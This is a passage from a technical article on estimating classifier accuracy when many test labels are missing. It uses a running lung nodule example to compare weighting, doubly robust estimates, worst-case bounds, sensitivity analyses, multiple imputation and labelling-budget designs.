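The standard errors in the table are close to what a single redrawn dataset would give. With 1,000 patients, the scaled version draws about 100 people with the disease, which adds 4.9 points of random error to the 6.5 points from plain weighting. The two combine to √(4.9² + 6.5²) = 8.1, close to the reported 8.0. The same calculation gives 9.7 for the bootstrap and 6.9 for the balanced version. Averaging 1,000 redrawn datasets should remove nearly all of this extra error, so the three methods probably differ because of how the simulation measured them.

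The choice between them then depends on practical matters. The balanced version distorts the prevalence, so accuracy and predictive values cannot be calculated directly from its redrawn data. Both scaled versions also need a second round of resampling to produce a confidence interval. If one correction takes 10 seconds, an interval based on 1,000 repetitions takes almost three hours.

In Arifin and Yusof's simulations with 200 patients, a prevalence of 10% and a true sensitivity of 90%, weighting and all three resampling methods estimated a sensitivity of about 83%, while the naive estimate was almost exactly right. This is probably because Arifin and Yusof discarded simulated studies in which any of the four combinations of test result and disease had no verified patients. Each study should contain 0.8 verified false negatives on average, so nearly half would contain none. Discarding those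 leaves only studies with too many false negatives, which lowers the estimated sensitivity. Even with full verification, the estimate after this selection was only about 87%. The naive estimate was accurate because its usual upward bias happened to cancel the effect.

### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate adds a second source of information, a prediction of how likely the classifier is to be right about each case. *Nonparametric Estimation of ROC Surfaces Under Verification Bias* (2016) lists it among four estimators that Alonzo and Pepe proposed in 2005 for medical tests with a continuous result. For accuracy, it takes the form

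estimate = average predicted correctness over all cases + (1/n) × sum over labelled cases of (actual correctness − predicted correctness) / labelling probability

where n is the number of cases, and actual correctness is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part fills in a prediction for every case. The second part uses the labelled cases to measure how wrong the predictions are and corrects for it.

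In the nodule example, suppose the evaluator predicts that the classifier is right about 80% of subtle nodules, but the true figure is 70%. The average prediction over all 1,000 nodules is 89%. Among the 40 labelled subtle nodules, the predictions imply 32 correct answers, but the labels show 28. Dividing the difference of −4 by 0.1 gives −40. Dividing that by the 1,000 nodules gives a correction of −4 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 85%.

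| Predicted accuracy on subtle nodules | Labelling probability used | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (wrong) | 0.1 (right) | 85% | 85% |
| 70% (right) | 0.2 (wrong) | 89% | 85% |
| 80% (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) | 89% | 87% |

The estimate is correct if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are correct. If both are wrong, it can still be biased.

Good predictions can also make the estimate more precise. Zou and colleagues study a related method that works with any existing prediction model, however poor, and uses the data to set how much the estimate relies on it. They prove that in large samples the result is at least as precise as weighting alone. In simulations with 50,000 cases, even using random numbers as predictions did no harm, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But the labelling probabilities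 in those simulations were never below 0.2, so the tests were easier than the nodule example, where subtle nodules have a labelling probability of 0.1.

The classifier under test can itself supply the predictions for sensitivity, the false alarm rate and the area under the ROC curve. For accuracy, however, using the classifier's own answers in place of the missing labels makes its predicted correctness 100% for every case, which adds no information.

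### Labelling that depends on something unrecorded

All these corrections assume that labels are missing at random, and the error can be large when they aren't. In the nodule example, suppose radiologists labelled the 40 subtle nodules they found least puzzling, and the classifier got 36 of them right instead of 28. The naive accuracy would be 94.7% and the weighted accuracy 93%, still far above the true 85%. The weights would still sum to exactly 1,000, so checking their total would not reveal the problem.

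A study of breast tumours allows a rare test of the assumption on real patients. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret evaluated a test that examines cells drawn from a tumour with a needle. Of the tumours with a negative needle test, 139 also had a tissue examination under the microscope, which found cancer in 24 (17%). The Begg and Greenes correction applied that rate to the other 632 tumours with a negative test, which added 109 missed cancers and lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

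But 472 of those 632 tumours had follow-up imaging, which found one cancer. At the 17% rate, there should have been about 80. Imaging is less reliable than tissue examination and may have missed some, but it is unlikely to have missed almost 80. Doctors probably ordered the tissue examination when other findings looked suspicious, so the 139 tumours were not a representative sample of those with a negative test. Here the naive sensitivity was probably closer to the truth than the corrected one.

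The hospital had recorded each tumour's size and the risk category from breast imaging. Weighting within those categories could have removed some of the error. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that a test's predictive values are biased if referral for the reference test depends on other patient information as well as on the test result. The basic Begg and Greenes correction starts from those predictive values.

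The same doubt applies to a diaphanography dataset that statisticians often use to demonstrate corrections, and which Arifin and Yusof analyse in both papers. Diaphanography is an old method of looking for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy, and correction reduces the estimated sensitivity from 79% to 29%. The reported percentages imply that the biopsies found 7 cancers among 51 patients with a negative test. If that rate held for everyone with a negative test, about 18% of the 900 patients would have had breast cancer. Doctors presumably had some other reason to biopsy patients whose test was negative, in which case 29% is too low.

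*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulated partial verification for programs that search electronic health records for patients with a disease. The uncorrected estimates were 13 points too high for sensitivity and 38 points too low for specificity. When a known rule determined which records were verified, the corrected sensitivity was only about half a point too high on average. When verification also depended on the disease, the corrected sensitivity was too low on average, and its confidence intervals missed the true value more often. Methods for an unknown labelling mechanism need further assumptions or can give only a range of possible values.

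### Kinds of case with no labels

Weighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled. If none of the 400 subtle nodules could be labelled, all the labelled nodules would be obvious and have the same weight. The weighted accuracy would equal the naive accuracy of 95%, and the total weight would be 600 instead of 1,000.

The same happens in most lung nodule benchmarks built on LIDC-IDRI. In the selection by Zhao and colleagues, none of the 612 nodules with a median malignancy score of 3 has a label, and all the other nodules have a weight of 1, so reweighting leaves the reported accuracy of 95.36% unchanged.

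A regression can hide the gap. Suppose an evaluator left out the malignancy score and modelled the labelling probability from diameter alone. In Qin and colleagues' count of the collection, 58% of nodules up to 10 mm across and 91% of those above 20 mm kept their labels. The regression would produce unremarkable weights of about 1.7 for small nodules and 1.1 for large ones, and the total weight would match the number of nodules. But the small nodules that radiologists could judge would represent those they could not. The accuracy estimate would be right only if the classifier did equally well on both, which is the assumption in doubt.

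If researchers could establish the diagnosis for 60 of the 612 excluded nodules, chosen at random, they could count each one as about ten. This would let them estimate the classifier's accuracy on all 2,557 nodules to within about 3 percentage points.

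## Imputed labels and worst-case bounds

An evaluator can bound the classifier's accuracy without labels for the 612 indeterminate nodules that Zhao and colleagues excluded, by assuming first that it was wrong about all of them and then that it was right about all of them. An accuracy of 95.36% on the other 1,945 nodules means about 1,855 correct answers, so accuracy on all 2,557 must be between 72.5% (1,855/2,557) and 96.5% (2,467/2,557).

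### Bounds that need no assumption

If f is the share of cases with labels and A₁ is the accuracy on them, then

lowest possible accuracy = f × A₁

highest possible accuracy = f × A₁ + (1 − f)

In the running example, the classifier is right about 541 of 580 labelled nodules, and another 420 nodules have no label. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is between 54.1%, if it is wrong about every unlabelled nodule, and 96.1%, if it is right about all of them. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, and they hold whatever the reason for the missing labels. The width of the range equals the share of cases without labels, so adding more cases does not narrow it if that share stays the same.

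Dervovic and Cashmore consider such bounds too loose to be useful. With 30% of labels missing, the range for accuracy is 30 points wide, and it can be much wider in clinical data. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) analyses heart scans of 2,688 patients, of whom only 471 had the definitive test, an X-ray examination of the arteries. The scan was right for 234 of the 471, so its accuracy on all patients could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. But if only 3% of labels were missing, the range would be three points wide, and an evaluator could publish it without defending any assumption.

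Bounds on the difference between two classifiers can also be much narrower than the bounds on each. If both give the same answer for an unlabelled nodule, they are both right or both wrong, so the missing label does not affect the difference. Suppose classifier A gets 541 of the labelled nodules right, classifier B gets 528, and they disagree on 100 of the 420 unlabelled ones. A's lead is then between (13 − 100)/1,000 and (13 + 100)/1,000, or −8.7 to +11.3 points. This range is 20 points wide, compared with 42 for each classifier's accuracy. Either classifier could still be better, but an evaluator would need labels for only those 100 nodules to determine which.

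### Varying the accuracy on unlabelled cases

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under a series of assumptions. ("Sensitivity" here does not mean the share of cancers found.) For overall accuracy, the only assumption needed is a value for the classifier's accuracy on the unlabelled cases.

| Assumed accuracy on the 420 unlabelled nodules | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 54.1% |
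| 50% | 75.1% |
| 61.7% | 80.0% |
| 73.6% (the true value) | 85.0% |
| 93.3% (same as the labelled nodules) | 93.3% |
| 100% | 96.1% |

The row that assumes equal accuracy on labelled and unlabelled nodules gives the naive estimate. The third row is useful to a hospital that requires at least 80% overall accuracy, because it shows that the classifier meets that standard if it gets at least 62% of the unlabelled nodules right. Radiologists can discuss whether that is likely.

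For Zhao and colleagues' selection, overall accuracy would be 84.5% if the classifier were 50% accurate on the indeterminate nodules, and 91.7% if it were 80% accurate on them. Both are well below the reported 95.36%.

Another way to narrow the range is to limit how much worse the classifier can be on unlabelled cases. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) does this for studies of causal effects. In its example, the risk of the outcome among people with missing data is between one third and three times the risk among the others. Applied to the nodules, this rule would limit the error rate on unlabelled nodules to 20.2%, three times the 6.7% rate on labelled ones. Accuracy on all nodules would then be between 87.6% and 95.2%.

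This range does not contain the true 85%, because the true error rate on unlabelled nodules is 26.4%, almost four times the rate on labelled ones. The labelled data already show that a factor of three is too small, because the classifier gets 30% of the labelled subtle nodules wrong, 4.5 times the overall error rate on labelled nodules. If all 420 unlabelled nodules were subtle, a factor of 4.5 would be right, and accuracy would be 83.5%.

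### Sensitivity and specificity together

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires two assumptions about the unlabelled cases, because these cases affect the number of cancers as well as the number of correct answers. In the version of the example where a fifth of both the labelled and the unlabelled nodules are malignant, the classifier correctly classifies 103 of the 116 labelled cancers and 438 of the 464 labelled benign nodules. It classifies 121 of the unlabelled nodules as malignant and 299 as benign. The evaluator has to assume how many of the 121 and how many of the 299 are cancers.

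| Cancers among the 121 called malignant | Cancers among the 299 called benign | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 121 | 0 | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| 121 | 299 | 41.8% | 94.4% |
| 0 | 299 | 24.8% | 74.9% |
| 97 (same rate as labelled) | 9 (same rate as labelled) | 90.2% | 93.5% |
| 47 (true value) | 37 (true value) | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The first four rows are the corners of a region that contains every possible pair of sensitivity and specificity. Kosinski and Barnhart (2003), in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test*, call it the test ignorance region. Plotting the region is more informative than reporting two separate ranges, because the ranges don't show which combinations are impossible. For example, sensitivity could be 94.5% or specificity could be 74.9%, but not both at once.

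Without further assumptions, sensitivity for the heart scans could be anywhere from 14% to almost 100%, and specificity from 3% to 84%. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that narrows these ranges with two ratios, one for patients with a positive scan and one for those with a negative scan. Each ratio measures how much more likely doctors are to verify a patient who has the disease than one who does not. A ratio of 1 in both groups means that labels are missing at random given the scan result, as Begg and Greenes assumed.

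Suppose n patients have a negative scan, and verification finds disease in s of them and no disease in r. If the ratio is k, then

estimated number with disease = n × (s/k) / (s/k + r)

The same formula applies to patients with a positive scan. These ratios are usually unknown, so the method takes a range for each. In the breast tumour study described earlier, the ratio would be about six if the rate that follow-up imaging found, one cancer in 472, applied to every tumour with a negative needle test and no tissue examination. Doctors would then have examined tissue from about 95% of the cancers but only 15% of the harmless tumours.

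The table applies ratios of 1 and 6 to the heart scans. Of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan, 195 had confirmed disease and 232 were confirmed free of it. For the 1,265 with a negative scan, the numbers were 5 and 39.

| Ratio, positive scans | Ratio, negative scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive estimate | | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 6 | 96.1% | 61.6% |
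| 6 | 1 | 54.9% | 47.3% |
| 6 | 6 | 86.9% | 49.8% |

A ratio of six may be wrong for heart disease. But if both ratios are between 1 and 6, specificity is between 47% and 62%, so the naive estimate of 14% is far too low. Sensitivity is much less certain, ranging from 55% to 96%, mainly because only five verified patients had the disease despite a negative scan.

### Why the data cannot show how labels went missing

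The data generally can't determine the right ratio. In the running example, 40 of the 400 subtle nodules have labels, 8 malignant and 32 benign, and two different explanations fit these numbers perfectly.

| | Labels missing at random | Doctors favour cancers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers among the 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Chance of a label, malignant | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a label, benign | 10% | 8.9% |
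| Expected labelled malignant nodules | 8 | 8 |
| Expected labelled benign nodules | 32 | 32 |
| Expected unlabelled nodules | 360 | 360 |

Both explanations would fit equally well even if the collection were a hundred times larger. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove that for any model in which data are missing not at random, there is a model in which data are missing at random that fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the missing values, which nobody can check.

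When only the labels are missing, the counterpart divides the unlabelled cases of each kind among the classes in the same proportions as the labelled cases of that kind, as Begg and Greenes also do.

A statistical test can detect labels missing not at random only under assumptions that rule out other explanations. For example, the test for informative labels by Sportisse and colleagues assumes that whether a case is labelled depends only on its class.

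Hu, Yu and Li (2024), in *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status*, show how much an assumption can contribute. They use logistic regression for two things, the chance of disease among verified patients and the chance of verification given the test result and the disease. If x is the test result and P(x) is the chance of disease among verified patients with that result, their model implies

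log odds of a missing label = a + b × x + log(1 − P(x) + e^β × P(x))

where β measures how strongly verification depends on the disease itself. If β is zero, the last term disappears and the log odds follow a straight line. Otherwise the line bends, and the shape of the bend reveals β. Hu, Yu and Li prove that under mild conditions this is enough to estimate the area under the ROC curve even when labels are missing not at random.

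But doctors could produce the same bend without knowing anything about the disease, for example by verifying nearly everyone above a certain test result and few people below it. The estimate of β is right only if the effect of the test result is a straight line on this scale. Hu, Yu and Li propose checks of how well both regressions fit the observed data. These checks can reveal a model that fits badly, but the result of Molenberghs and colleagues implies that they cannot show which of two models is correct when both fit equally well.

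Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with an opinion survey whose true answer later became known. A month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence, 2,074 people were asked whether they supported independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know". The government counted staying at home as a "no", so the aim was to estimate the share who would both vote and support independence.

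| Method | Estimated "yes" share |
| --- | --- |
| Ignoring people with missing answers | 92.8% |
| Worst-case bounds | 69.4% to 90.4% |
| Nine models with different accounts of the missing answers | 74.1% to 89.2% |
| Missing at random, two main questions | 89.2% |
| Missing at random, with a related third question | 88.3% |
| Result of the plebiscite | 88.5% |

The naive estimate is outside the worst-case bounds because the naive method discarded people who had answered "no" to one question and left the other unanswered, although a single "no" was enough to determine how they counted. An evaluator can make a similar mistake by dropping cases for which partial information, such as years of stable scans, already determines the label.

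Four of the nine models fit the observed answers perfectly, yet their estimates differed widely. Assuming that answers were missing at random gave the estimate closest to the plebiscite result, which Molenberghs and colleagues take as support for using that assumption in the main analysis. For the breast tumours, however, the same assumption led to a large overestimate of the number of missed cancers. Because the two examples conflict, they give little guidance on whether to use the assumption for a new dataset.

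### Information that narrows the range

The share of cancers in the whole population is often available from another source, such as a cancer registry. If the evaluator knows that 200 of the 1,000 nodules are malignant, and 116 of those already have labels, then 84 of the unlabelled nodules must be malignant. This narrows the possible ranges, even though the evaluator does not know which 84 they are.

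| | No assumption | 20% malignant | Naive estimate | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 54.1–96.1% | 75.6–92.4% | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity | 24.8–94.5% | 51.5–93.5% | 88.8% | 75.0% |
| Specificity | 74.9–96.6% | 81.6–92.1% | 94.4% | 87.5% |

This number is enough to prove that the naive accuracy and specificity are too high. It helps less with sensitivity, because the 84 cancers could be mostly among the nodules the classifier flagged or mostly among those it missed.

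Hospitals can also use a less invasive reference test, such as follow-up imaging instead of surgery, for patients who did not have the definitive one. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found three statistical methods for combining the two kinds of results. Combining them introduces its own bias if the two tests would disagree about the same patient, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that this bias can go in either direction.

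*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between doctors to tighten Manski's bounds. For example, one clinic might biopsy 90% of its nodules. If the classifier correctly classifies 79% of all the clinic's nodules and misclassifies 11%, its accuracy there is between 79% and 89%. A second clinic might biopsy half of its nodules, with 48% of the total classified correctly and 2% incorrectly, which gives a range of 48% to 98%. If the two clinics' patients are comparable, the narrower range applies to both. The naive accuracies, which count only biopsied nodules, are 88% and 96%, which suggests that the second clinic avoids biopsying difficult nodules.

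Economists and computer scientists study the same problem in lending and criminal justice, where they call it "selective labels". A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) sets a limit on how far the outcome rate can differ between labelled and unlabelled cases with the same recorded data. A limit of zero means that labels are missing at random, and removing the limit gives the worst-case bounds.

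In the nodule example, the size of this gap depends on what the evaluator has recorded. Among nodules that the classifier called malignant, 80% of the labelled ones and 39% of the unlabelled ones are cancers, a gap of 41 points. If the dataset includes the subtlety score, the evaluator can compare labelled and unlabelled nodules of equal subtlety, and the gap disappears because labelling in this example depends only on subtlety. Recording why a case was hard to label can therefore help more than applying a sophisticated method afterwards.

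Recent work has not removed the need for such information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (June 2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who may know things that the recorded data omit. For that situation it derives ranges rather than a single estimate, and only for particular ways of scoring errors. To get a single estimate, it assumes that labels are missing at random given the recorded data and that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

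### Imputing biopsy results

Multiple imputation fills in the missing labels with plausible values many times and averages the results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies it to a prostate cancer screening study in which 403 men had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Men with at least one positive result were offered a biopsy. Biopsies of 166 men revealed 16 significant cancers.

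The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the biopsied men, predicting cancer from the three test results. They used it to calculate each unbiopsied man's probability of cancer, then randomly labeled him "cancer" or "no cancer" according to that probability. They calculated the sensitivity and specificity of each test as if all 403 men had been biopsied. They repeated the draws 100 times, averaged the estimates, and used the variation within and between the completed datasets to calculate confidence intervals.

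Imputation raised the estimated specificity of MRI from 50.7% among biopsied men to about 79%. Sensitivity was 87.5% before imputation and either 82.2% or 87.5% after it, depending on the type of logistic regression. Begg and Greenes's method gave similar figures, with a specificity of 78.9% and a sensitivity of 87.9%.

The specificity estimate is much better supported than the sensitivity estimate. Of the 237 men without a biopsy, 220 were negative on all three tests, and only one man with three negative results had a biopsy. The regression therefore predicted the cancer risk of the 220 almost entirely from data on men with at least one positive test. A sensitivity analysis that assumes none of the other 17 unbiopsied men had cancer shows how much this affects the estimates.

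| Cancers among the 220 men negative on all tests | MRI sensitivity | MRI specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 78.0% |

Five cancers among 220 men would lower the sensitivity by 21 points but hardly change the specificity. With the second type of regression, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity after imputation is 64% to 97%, which includes the sensitivity for five cancers but not for ten. This interval assumes that the regression is right about men with three negative tests, which a single biopsy cannot establish.

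### Imputing test labels for a classifier

Dervovic and Cashmore adapted multiple imputation to evaluate two-class machine learning classifiers. Their method requires a calibrated probability for each missing label, meaning that of the cases given a 20% probability of being positive, about 20% are positive. Classifier scores are often badly calibrated, so a separate program, the calibrator, first converts each score into a probability. Dervovic and Cashmore fitted the calibrator on labelled cases held out from training.

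The method then draws a label for every unlabelled case, with the calibrated probability, and calculates the accuracy or another metric on the completed test set. Repeating this, say, 100 times gives a distribution of the metric instead of a single figure. They also derive a shortcut that replaces the draws with a bell curve. For accuracy, its centre is

(correct labelled cases + sum over unlabelled cases of the probability that the classifier is right) / all cases

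The probability that the classifier is right about a case is the calibrated probability that the case is positive if it predicts positive, and one minus that probability if it predicts negative.

They tested the method on six tabular datasets, including bank marketing, credit risk, diabetes and video game results, but not on images. For each dataset they trained ten classifiers on different parts of the data and hid 10%, 20% or 30% of the test labels in two separate ways, which gave 120 comparisons. Because they had hidden the labels themselves, they could compare each estimate with the value on the complete test set.

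The table shows the average error, in percentage points, with 30% of labels missing completely at random.

| Treatment of missing labels | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | ROC area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Drawn with calibrated probabilities | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Drawn with the overall share of positives | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Drawn by tossing a coin | 7.5 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 11.8 |

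Calibrated imputation had the smallest error on every metric, though for accuracy the gain over ignoring the missing cases was less than half a point. Crude imputation was usually worse than no imputation because it gives every case the same probability, regardless of what the classifier has learned, and many of the drawn labels therefore conflict with correct predictions.

The comparison behind the large improvement in the ROC area is doubtful. Labels missing completely at random do not bias the area, so ignoring them should cause only a small chance error that shrinks as fewer labels go missing. But the error was about 10 points whether 10%, 20% or 30% of labels were missing. It more likely comes from how the baseline was computed, for example from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores.

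In a second set of experiments, Dervovic and Cashmore varied the share of positives among the hidden labels from 10% to 90%. All methods did worse than in the first set. Calibrated imputation still generally had the smaller error, but by a narrower margin. The exception was recall, for which ignoring the missing cases worked better.

The theory predicts this exception. Labels were hidden at random within each class, and such class-dependent missingness does not bias recall, but imputation introduces an error. If most of the hidden labels are negative, a calibrator fitted on ordinary data overestimates the number of positives among them, which distorts the recall estimate.

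### From tabular data to medical images

In these experiments, Dervovic and Cashmore avoided an important difficulty of medical image benchmarks by fitting the calibrator on fully labelled data from the same population as the test set. If radiologists label mostly obvious nodules, the calibrator has to learn mostly from those.

In the running example, 80% of the labelled nodules that the classifier classifies as malignant are malignant, and 97% of those it classifies as benign are benign. A calibrator that learned these two rates and applied them to the 420 unlabelled nodules would estimate that the classifier gets 387 right, but the true number is 309.

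| Calibrator | Centre of the distribution | Middle 95% of draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from labelled nodules, ignoring subtlety | 92.8% | 91.8–93.8% |
| Correct rates for subtle and obvious nodules | 85.0% | 83.5–86.5% |

The first distribution is nearly eight points too high, yet it is narrower than the correct one and so looks more precise. A calibrator that overestimates how often the classifier is right produces draws that vary less.

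Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their method tolerates a calibrator that makes mistakes on individual cases, as long as it is right on average. The proof covers random errors that cancel out, but not a calibrator that is overconfident about nearly every difficult image.

Including the subtlety score in the calibrator would correct the centre of the draws, since labels in this example are missing at random given subtlety, but the spread would still be too small. The calibrator would have to learn the rates for subtle nodules from 40 labels, and the weighted estimate based on the same 40 labels had a standard error of about 3 points. The draws treat the calibrated probabilities as known, so their standard deviation is only 0.8 points. Refitting the calibrator on a resampled set of labels before each round of draws would include the missing uncertainty.

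Dervovic and Cashmore advise users to test the method on their own data before relying on it. For medical images, the test should imitate the way difficult cases lose their labels. An evaluator could fit the calibrator on only the 540 labelled obvious nodules, then use it to predict how many of the 40 labelled subtle ones the classifier gets right. The prediction would be about 38, while the actual count, based on the labels, is 28. A gap that large would be a good reason to report a range instead of the imputed estimate.

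## Building and reporting a test set that keeps its difficult cases

An evaluator who can still obtain some of the missing labels can estimate accuracy directly instead of reporting only a range. Labelling a random sample of the unlabelled cases gives an unbiased estimate, regardless of why the labels are missing, because chance alone determines which of those cases are labelled.

### Labelling a random sample of the unlabelled cases

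In the running example, 580 of 1,000 nodules have labels, and the classifier is right about 541 of them. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 of the other 420 nodules at random, establishes the truth about each, and finds that the classifier was right about 74. Each of the 100 stands for 4.2 nodules, so

estimated accuracy = (541 + 4.2 × 74) / 1,000 = 85.2%

standard error = 0.42 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 1.8 points

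The 95% interval is about 82% to 89%, which contains the true 85%. Reweighting the original labels gave a standard error of about 3 points and required assuming that labelling depended only on subtlety. The random sample doesn't require that assumption, and its estimate is fairly precise because the new labels are needed only to estimate accuracy on 42% of the nodules.

Labelling more easy cases would not help. If radiologists labelled the remaining 60 obvious nodules, the naive accuracy would rise from 93.3% to 93.4%. Adding 1,000 labelled obvious nodules from another hospital would raise it to 94.4%, further from the true accuracy.

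Sensitivity remains less certain than accuracy. The 100 nodules would include only about 20 cancers, which leaves a standard error of about 5 points.

The method also depends on labeling nearly every nodule sampled. If ten patients representing 42 nodules cannot be traced, the estimate becomes a range 4.2 points wide. Replacing them with ten patients who are easier to trace would bring back the original bias.

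*How I failed machine learning in medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2021) suggests relabelling part of a dataset when someone discovers a problem with it. In the Shanghai scoliosis study, relabelling was part of the design, and researchers X-rayed a random 300 of the students who had screened negative.

### Where the new labels come from

Doctors should not biopsy a harmless-looking nodule just to complete a benchmark. Pavlou and colleagues note that giving every patient the same definitive test may be clinically or ethically inappropriate. The evaluator can start with hospital records, because some of the 100 patients will have had a biopsy or further scans after the original image. The evaluator can then invite others for a follow-up scan and reserve biopsy for cases where a doctor would recommend it anyway.

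Follow-up has to be long enough for symptoms of the disease to appear. Pavlou and colleagues describe a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis, in which the studies' average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity, presumably because some patients counted as healthy had not yet developed symptoms.

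A panel of readers is faster, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier, as the dermatologists seemed to do on difficult lesions with a biopsy. Panel members should not see the classifier's output, because a reader who knows the classifier flagged a scan may search it more carefully for disease, which biases the reference label towards the classifier's answer.

The simplest way to keep difficult cases in a new test set is to enrol every eligible patient over a fixed period, before anyone knows which cases will be hard. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg veins. A study that enrolled patients consecutively found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies without consecutive enrolment reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 92% to 100%, possibly because they left out complex patients and ambiguous scans. Other differences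 between the studies may also account for part of the gap.

### Spending a labelling budget

If nobody has labelled any of the 1,000 nodules and the budget covers 200 labels, the evaluator can choose how many to spend on each group. For overall accuracy, the standard error is smallest when

labels for a group ∝ size of the group × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

A group needs more labels if it is large or if the classifier's accuracy on it is close to 50%, where each result is hardest to predict. If accuracy is 95% on the 600 obvious nodules and 70% on the 400 subtle ones, the rule assigns 83 of 200 labels to the obvious nodules and 117 to the subtle ones. The evaluator has to guess the two accuracies in advance or estimate them from a small pilot.

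| Labels (obvious, subtle) | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Standard error, all nodules | Standard error, subtle nodules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 186, 14 (same ratio as the original labels) | 93.3% | 85% | 5.0 points | 12.2 points |
| 120, 80 (same ratio as the population) | 85.0% | 85% | 2.4 points | 5.1 points |
| 83, 117 (best for overall accuracy) | 80.4% | 85% | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
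| 50, 150 | 76.3% | 85% | 2.4 points | 3.7 points |

Oversampling subtle nodules makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise than sampling in proportion to the population, but it improves the estimate for subtle nodules more. Using 150 of the 200 labels on subtle nodules gives the same overall precision as proportional sampling and cuts the standard error for subtle nodules from 5.1 to 3.7 points.

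This design requires some measure of difficulty for every image before labelling begins, such as one radiologist's subtlety score or a model's uncertainty. A measure that separates easy from difficult cases poorly makes the weighted estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the evaluator set the selection probabilities and therefore knows them.

Benchmark makers who sample this way need to publish each case's selection probability with its label. A user who ignored the weights in the last row would report an accuracy of 76%, which is too low and as misleading as the overestimate of 93%.

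### Keeping cases without a single right answer

Some cases have no obtainable answer, however large the budget. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of plasma cells in bone marrow. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma requires at least 10% of the cells to be abnormal plasma cells of a single origin, and experienced haematologists disagree about which borderline cells count. A majority vote gives each cell a label but doesn't record the disagreement. Gitau argues that a dataset's documentation should always include a measure of agreement between the readers who labelled it.

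A benchmark maker can instead keep the case and record how many readers gave each answer. Lionetti and colleagues give a formula for the vote-based area under the ROC curve described earlier. If p is the share of readers who called an image malignant, then

soft area = sum of p(higher) × (1 − p(lower)) over all pairs of images / (sum of p × sum of (1 − p))

where "higher" and "lower" are the images to which the classifier gave the higher and lower score. A pair adds most to the total when readers agree that the higher-scored image is malignant and the lower-scored one benign.

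Suppose five radiologists vote on four nodules, and two programs rank the nodules from most to least suspicious.

| Nodule | Votes for malignant | p | Rank, program X | Rank, program Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The values of p add up to 2, and so do the values of 1 − p, so the denominator is 2 × 2 = 4. For program Y, the six pairs contribute 0.4 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.36, so its soft area is 3.36/4 = 0.84. Program X ranks nodule 3 above nodule 2, so that pair contributes 0.16 instead of 0.36, and X's soft area is 0.79.

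| Treatment of nodules 2 and 3 | Program X | Program Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Vote shares | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Leaving out the two disputed nodules hides the difference between the programs, while labeling them by majority vote exaggerates it, since the nodules differ by a single vote. Using vote shares as the labels puts program Y slightly ahead, which is about as large a lead as these votes can support.

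No ranking of these four nodules could score above 0.84, so a soft area is hard to interpret without the highest possible value beside it. Lionetti and colleagues give two versions of the formula, which produce different results for fractional labels because one version pairs each image with itself. Including those pairs would add 0.12 to both soft areas here but almost nothing in a test set of hundreds of images. With more than two classes, users have to apply the measure to one class, or one pair of classes, at a time.

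A test set should also record when a reader gave no opinion. The breast tissue data that Olayinka analysed distinguish a reader who looked at an area and marked no nucleus from one who never annotated the area. When readers worked without an algorithm's suggestions, 91 of 5,720 possible answers were missing because the reader never annotated the area, and 80 of those concerned nuclei that the tested program had classified as negative. Treating the missing answers as "no" would have added 80 agreements and 11 disagreements with the program about nuclei that the reader never assessed.

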